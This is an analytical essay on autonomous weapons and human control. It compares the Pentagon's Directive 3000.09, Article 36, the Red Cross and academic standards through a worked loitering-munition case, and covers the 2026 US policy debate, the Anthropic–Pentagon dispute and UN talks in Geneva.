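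Schwarz and Renic call the belief that autonomous weapons will morally outperform people "an article of faith". The outpost example doesn't need that faith because its numbers are stipulated, but a real army would have to establish them. Heller demands that states prove lawful performance, and for a sentry that proof would have to cover unusual surrenders.

Adding up deaths also hides who bears the risk. The sentry lowers a civilian's chance of being shot from 1.9 to 0.5 per cent, but raises the chance for a soldier who surrenders in the unusual way from 20 per cent to certainty. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons without adding up deaths, and consider the fair distribution of risk the crucial question. Soldiers accept more danger than civilians, but a soldier who has surrendered is entitled to protection too. It is hard to see how an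 army could justify his certain death when a human operator could usually prevent it.

### Mercy and restraint

All these figures count only people whom nobody was allowed to kill, but soldiers sometimes also spare people they could lawfully shoot. Suppose an enemy soldier, off duty and far from his rifle, washes his shirt in a stream within range of the outpost. The law generally allows a guard to shoot him, but the guard watches him for a minute and lets him finish. An automated sentry with a perfect record would shoot him, and the figures would not count that as an error.

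The judgment gap matters here because mercy often depends on something a person sees at the last moment. In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) find it plausible that robots will lack capacities people need for moral decisions, such as empathy. But even compassionate people could not spare the man at the stream if their last decision was to switch on the sentry a month earlier.

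An army that replaced its guards with a machine could measure part of the restraint it would lose. Suppose guards have 200 opportunities to shoot people who appear to be lawful targets, and hold their fire 30 times. Investigators later find that six of the 30 were civilians. Those six refusals prevented mistakes, as did some of the refusals that drone crews described to Chapa and Campo, and a machine that shot the six would have a higher error rate. The other 24 refusals spared lawful targets. If a machine shot those 24 people, a count of wrongful deaths would not include them.

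It is easy to count the 24 men, but harder to say how much sparing them matters. If four of them return the next week and kill two guards, the army has lost two lives by holding back. If none of them ever fights again, shooting them would have gained almost nothing. People who think enemy soldiers' lives matter little will consider only the two dead guards. The numbers would also be hard to collect, because refusals usually leave no record, as with the drone crews.

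A soldier who is free to spare someone is also free to be cruel. A guard whose friend died that morning may shoot a prisoner out of revenge, which an automated sentry would never do. If the troops in Arkin's survey were typical, a comparison that counted every act of mercy might well still favour the machine.

Commanders can also decide on some restraint in advance. The sentry's commander could order it to ignore lone men without weapons who stay more than 200 metres away, and the man at the stream would live. Nobody would deserve praise for sparing him in particular, which Purves and colleagues call a "merit gap" and consider much less serious than a responsibility gap. They are probably right, since he survives either way. The more serious loss is restraint in situations nobody thought to program for, such as when a soldier still has his rifle but is carrying a wounded friend.

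Using such weapons may also change the people who remain involved. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) argue that autonomous weapons dehumanise their users as well as their targets. They argue that moral restraint erodes when superiors authorise killing and it becomes routine. A commander who has watched the sentry fire 200 times may stop asking whether the next killing is necessary.

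Alexander expects many users to feel more than this. He borrows an example from the French philosopher Bruno Latour of a chimpanzee knocking down a banana with a stick. Latour holds that the animal and the stick act together, and Alexander thinks a soldier and an autonomous weapon may become "enmeshed" in a similar way. Bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots and sometimes held something like funerals for them. Alexander also cites the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels a regret that a bystander does not, and people would think less of him if he felt nothing.

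Alexander concludes from this that some operators may suffer moral injury, lasting damage to the conscience, when their weapon kills unlawfully. His argument is about what operators feel, and does not show that a person and a machine together form a moral agent or that the person is to blame. The evidence is also indirect, because the bomb-disposal robots protected their teams and killed nobody. But if he is right, autonomous weapons would spare soldiers less suffering than some of the weapons' supporters expect, and that suffering might do some good. The sentry's commander might be so distressed by a recording of the first man who walked up to the wire with his rifle over his head that he would switch the gun off before the other four arrived.

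## Rules on how much human judgment is required

Before an army installs an automatic sentry or launches a drone that finds its own targets, it needs to know what a person must decide and when. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but governments, campaigners, scholars and the Red Cross have proposed several standards. The US military has had its own standard since 2012.

### What the Pentagon requires

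The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". Many people, including some officials, have mistakenly believed that the policy requires a human in the loop. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the directive has no such requirement and does not ban autonomous weapons.

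The directive's other requirements are more specific. A weapon must finish its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise stop or request new input from an operator. Its controls must show trained operators what the system is doing and how to switch its functions on and off. Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander who intends a two-day search of a whole province can satisfy the first requirement as long as the weapon keeps to those limits.

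Most autonomous weapons need two senior reviews, one before development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. If developers approved a targeting model for forests and a commander wants to use it in a desert, the change should lead to new reviews, provided someone recognizes that the difference matters.

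These reviews are not required for semiautonomous weapons or for supervised defences that protect bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or drones from sudden or massed attacks. The exemption for defences covers only those that fire at equipment, so a sentry gun that shoots people at a base's perimeter would still need review. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the reviews, but not the requirement for human judgment.

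The policy does not cover mines or cyber weapons. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that it binds the Defense Department but not the CIA, which has played an active part in American drone strikes. Michael Horowitz, who studied automation bias with Kahn, was the Pentagon official in charge of emerging capabilities policy when the 2023 text appeared. According to Breaking Defense, he told reporters that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon and does not cover early laboratory work and field experiments.

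### Meaningful human control

In 2013 the campaign group Article 36 proposed that every attack should be under "meaningful human control". It set out three requirements in its early papers. People planning an attack must have adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects and why a system has proposed a particular object as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

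Human control is not "meaningful" if the person merely presses a button when a light comes on. Article 36 would object to the 20-second approvals that Israeli officers described to +972, even though a person approved every target.

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published a more abstract account of human control, which sets two conditions and does not depend on a person steering the machine at each moment. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, *tracing*, requires that at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

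Suppose a commander wants to destroy tanks because they are about to attack a village. A drone that strikes a tank whose crew is climbing out to surrender has identified the tank correctly, but it does not track her reason for attacking it or her reasons for sparing people who surrender. If neither she nor anyone else in the chain understands that the drone ignores surrender, it also fails the tracing condition. Having a person watch on a screen would not necessarily fix either failure.

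Under this version, a system could in principle satisfy both conditions hours after anyone last looked at the target, if it responded well enough to what it found, while a hurried officer with a perfect video link could fail them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions therefore address whether the judgment is any good, which the judgment gap leaves out. But the conditions are hard for an army to test. A reviewer can time a flight, whereas deciding whether software responds to "the relevant reasons" requires agreement on what those reasons are in cases nobody has foreseen.

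### Limits on targets, time and place

The International Committee of the Red Cross prefers rules that a commander can check against a plan. Since 2021 it has urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people cannot adequately predict. It would allow others only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or radars, and only where no civilians are present. It also wants states to limit how long the weapons operate, over how large an area and on what scale, so that people can make a judgment about a specific attack. People should supervise the weapons closely enough to intervene and switch them off in time.

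The military lawyer Adam Cook offers a shorter test based on time, geography and discernment. Time is how long the weapon acts without a person, geography is where it may act, and discernment is how well it can distinguish what it may attack from what it may not. The first two resemble the Red Cross's limits on duration and area, while the third concerns the weapon's own ability.

The standards ask for different things on the four measures of the judgment gap.

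| Standard | Time since the last judgment | What people must know | How specific the target must be | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive | Within the commander's intended limits; no maximum | How the weapon works and its status | A type of object is enough if the weapon passes senior review | Procedures for switching functions off; the weapon stops or asks if it cannot keep to its limits |
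| Article 36 | A person starts each attack | The target area, the weapon's effects and why the system proposed that object | An individual attack | Refusal before each attack |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No fixed limit | At least one person understands the system and their responsibility for it | Whatever the relevant moral reasons require | Not always necessary if the system responds to those reasons |
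| Red Cross | Limited, with no single figure | Enough to judge a specific attack | Objects that are military by nature, never people | Supervision and timely deactivation |
| Cook | Limited | How well the weapon discriminates | Depends on discernment | Not a separate part of the test |

### Two hours over a hundred square kilometres

One case shows how much these differences matter. An officer launches a loitering munition to search a square of farmland, ten kilometres on each side, for up to two hours. Its software recognises armoured vehicles. Satellite images taken that morning show an enemy armoured unit somewhere in the square, and some farmers are still working there. The enemy is jamming radio signals, so after launch nobody can monitor what the munition's sensors detect or call it off.

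Suppose it flies at 100 kilometres an hour and its camera covers a strip 500 metres wide. It would search 50 square kilometres an hour and need the full two hours to cover the square once. It may therefore reach the last field almost two hours after the officer launched it, and even longer after the satellite took its picture.

The Pentagon's directive probably permits this search. The directive excludes "a general class of targets or a specific type of target" from the term "specific target group", so the officer has not selected such a group. The munition therefore counts as autonomous and needs both senior reviews. If it passes them for this kind of target and terrain, the officer may use it without seeing the vehicle it hits, provided the officer takes appropriate care under the law of war.

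The directive incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which call for an ability "to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This munition might not meet this requirement because nobody can deactivate it by radio. A reviewer might accept an automatic shutdown instead, but software that has misidentified a combine harvester as a tank may not detect the error.

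Article 36's standard forbids the search, at least if each strike counts as a separate attack. The officer takes a positive action at launch but never learns why the munition chose a particular vehicle. A lawyer could argue that the standard allows the search because the whole flight is one attack, over which the officer exercised judgment in advance, but a two-hour flight over 100 square kilometres is hard to call an individual attack.

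The Red Cross's limits also rule out this munition. Tanks are an acceptable type of target, but there are farmers in the square and no link that would let a person intervene. The missing link would be a problem even if the farmers had left. If the munition targeted trucks, the type of target would also be unacceptable, since many trucks are civilian.

The philosophical version can't be applied without a description of the software. Software that recognises only the shape of a tank would fail to track the officer's reasons if it encountered an abandoned tank with children playing on it. Current software would probably fail in some such cases. Cook's test also depends on discernment. The same two hours would be much easier to defend under it if the munition reliably recognised a military radar in an empty desert.

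A smaller search area makes the attack easier to justify under almost every standard. This munition can search a square two kilometres on each side, or four square kilometres, in just under five minutes. Suppose there is one farm vehicle in each square kilometre, and the software mistakes one farm vehicle in 500 for an armoured one. If the munition finds no real target first, the chance of at least one mistaken detection is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18 per cent, in the large square, which has 100 farm vehicles. In the small square, which has four, it is 1 − 0.998^4, or about 0.8 per cent. To use the small square, the officer would also have to know roughly where the enemy was, which a long search makes unnecessary.

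If a working video link lets an operator approve each target, Article 36's objection largely disappears, and so does the Red Cross's objection to the lack of supervision. Under the directive, such a munition counts as semiautonomous and needs no senior review, provided it has no intended autonomous mode. According to Just Security, the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself but waits for an operator's final decision. Its category depends largely on how its makers and users choose to operate it.

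The directive does not settle a case that falls between these. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The original formation was a specific target group, but it is unclear whether the drones may now search for its tanks one by one. If they can't distinguish those tanks from others of the same model, they are in effect searching for a type of target.

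### The American rules in late 2026

President Trump's June memorandum ordered an update of the directive, which then became the centre of a Washington debate over whether the United States had adequate safeguards for bombing with AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and criticizes "undue bureaucracy", but it also requires national security agencies to adopt only AI designed to be "controllable". It defines this as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action "as needed". The updated directive has to be consistent with this requirement. A strict reading would rule out the jammed munition, since nobody can monitor or correct it, but the words "as needed" leave the Pentagon room to read the requirement less strictly.

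The revised targeting doctrine that Bloomberg reviewed points towards less human control. It warns that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". According to the report on NDTV, the doctrine recognises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official said the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

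The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should begin operating by October 1, 2027. Hegseth named the effort Project Agincourt, after the battle that Chapa uses to illustrate a small judgment gap, though the command's drones may leave a much larger one.

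Congress has mainly legislated reporting requirements. The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about changes to the directive within 30 days. The act for 2025 requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until 2029. These laws help Congress monitor the Pentagon but let the Pentagon decide what "appropriate" means. Congress could ask for more when it considers the new command, because a combatant command needs congressional authorisation. The memo that Vincent obtained orders officials to confer with Congress by December 31, 2026, but adds that Hegseth can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not legislate.

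### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that sells AI to an armed force can also limit its use by contract. In a public statement in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would not let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons because current models were not reliable enough and the company would not knowingly endanger American troops or civilians. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable.

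Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, replied that the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. But he insisted that the department must be able to use the model for all lawful purposes, and that no company could dictate how it made operational decisions. Hegseth demanded the same unrestricted access.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed less about what the Pentagon should do that year than about who should decide it. The directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon, so "all lawful purposes" could include a fully autonomous one that had passed senior review. Parnell described the department's intentions, which it could change, and Anthropic wanted a restriction that would still apply if it did. The Pentagon's worry is also reasonable, because an elected government, unlike a company, answers for military policy, and no commander wants to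 discover during a battle that a supplier has withdrawn a system.

The June memorandum adopted the Pentagon's position. It requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or disable or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is narrower because it applies only to repeated conduct, but a company that insisted on such limits could still risk losing its contracts.

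By early October, an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Contract limits now look like a weak safeguard in the United States. Even before the ruling, the Pentagon could turn to a competitor with fewer conditions, and Anthropic's restriction would not have applied to an officer who approved Maven's targets too quickly.

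### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and booby traps. They decide by consensus, so one country can block a new rule. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026.

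UN talks on killer robots ended without a binding agreement. Before the convention's review conference in November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

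On November 21 the conference reached a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The agreement is progress because the experts now have to produce a text, but the states that opposed a binding mandate can also block a binding text in 2028.

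The UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, has gone further, though its resolutions do not bind states. In October its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution in which, according to the Red Cross, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. In 2023, 164 states voted for the committee's first resolution on autonomous weapons, so support for international action has stayed broad but has not grown. The number in Geneva is smaller, but the convention has only 128 parties. A hundred of them would be 78 per cent, not far below the 84 per cent of UN members that 163 represents.

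Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. They would not need the United States or Russia to agree, but those countries could refuse to join. The treaty might still influence them by making the weapons harder to sell or to use alongside allies.

### Whether vague words can bind anyone

Every standard in the table contains a word that two honest officers could read differently. Human Rights Watch criticizes the 2023 directive for failing to clarify the ambiguities of the old one, and the Arms Control Association notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" is still undefined. American officials chose the phrase partly for its flexibility. Just Security reports that in 2016 they told the UN that the right level of judgment varies with the setting. The wording has since become central to the American position at the UN, according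 to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank.

The American argument is partly right, because a ten-minute limit would be far too strict for a mine that detects submarines by sound and perhaps too lax for a drone over a market. But a flexible directive could still require the commander to record the target description, the time, the area and the reasons for expecting no civilians, and could set a default maximum that only a senior officer could exceed. Investigators could then compare the record with what happened.

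### Checking what happened inside the weapon

Rules requiring human approval are harder to verify than limits on missiles, which inspectors can count, because the difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be a software setting. An army could show inspectors the first version and switch to the second in battle. Even the United States reveals little about how it applies its policy. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon stayed quiet about its reviews of lethal autonomous weapons nine months after it updated the directive.

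Wreckage with no antenna, like that of the Russian drones examined after the attack in Zaporizhzhia, is strong evidence that nobody could have supervised the weapon in flight, but it doesn't show how carefully someone planned the attack. A requirement for a working link, a recorded time limit or a stored image of each target would be easier to check than a requirement for "meaningful" control because it would leave more evidence. An army that controls the records can still alter them or keep them secret.

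### The cost of slower decisions

Suppose 12 drones attack a base and will all arrive one minute after its radar detects them. If an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the base can fire at only six of them. Attacks like this are the strongest argument for letting a weapon fire without waiting for approval, and the directive already exempts supervised defences of this kind from senior review.

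Reviews are now under pressure to move faster too. In September Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that lawyers should normally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. The memo does not change the rules on using these weapons. Faster reviews may save lives at a base under attack, provided they rest on good tests.

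The argument from speed is much weaker for the munition over the farmland, because thirty seconds of human thought would take up less than half a per cent of a two-hour flight. A rule requiring approval would, however, stop the army from using the weapon where jamming cuts the link. That may be a serious disadvantage against a strong enemy, and it could push commanders towards artillery, which might kill more farmers. A fair comparison would have to include what the army would do instead.

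### What rules about weapons leave out

A focus on weapons can miss judgments now made elsewhere. Suppose the officer keeps the munition on the ground and an unarmed surveillance drone searches the square instead. Software on a distant server labels an object as a tank, and a tired captain approves it after 20 seconds. A howitzer then fires ordinary shells at the coordinates.

Directive 3000.09 does not cover any part of this attack, because it exempts unarmed platforms, systems that are not weapons and unguided munitions. The new mandate in Geneva concerns lethal autonomous weapons, so a treaty based on it might not apply either. But if the software has mistaken a harvester for a tank, the farmer is in much the same danger as before.

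Just Security suggests that autonomy may come to lie less in any single weapon than in a network of connected systems, and urges the Pentagon to address this when it updates the directive. The Pentagon could apply the duty of human judgment to the attack, whatever equipment carries it out. Article 36's demand that people know why a system proposed a particular object would then cover the captain as well. He would have to see the image and the software's other possible identifications of the object, and would need more than 20 seconds to review them.
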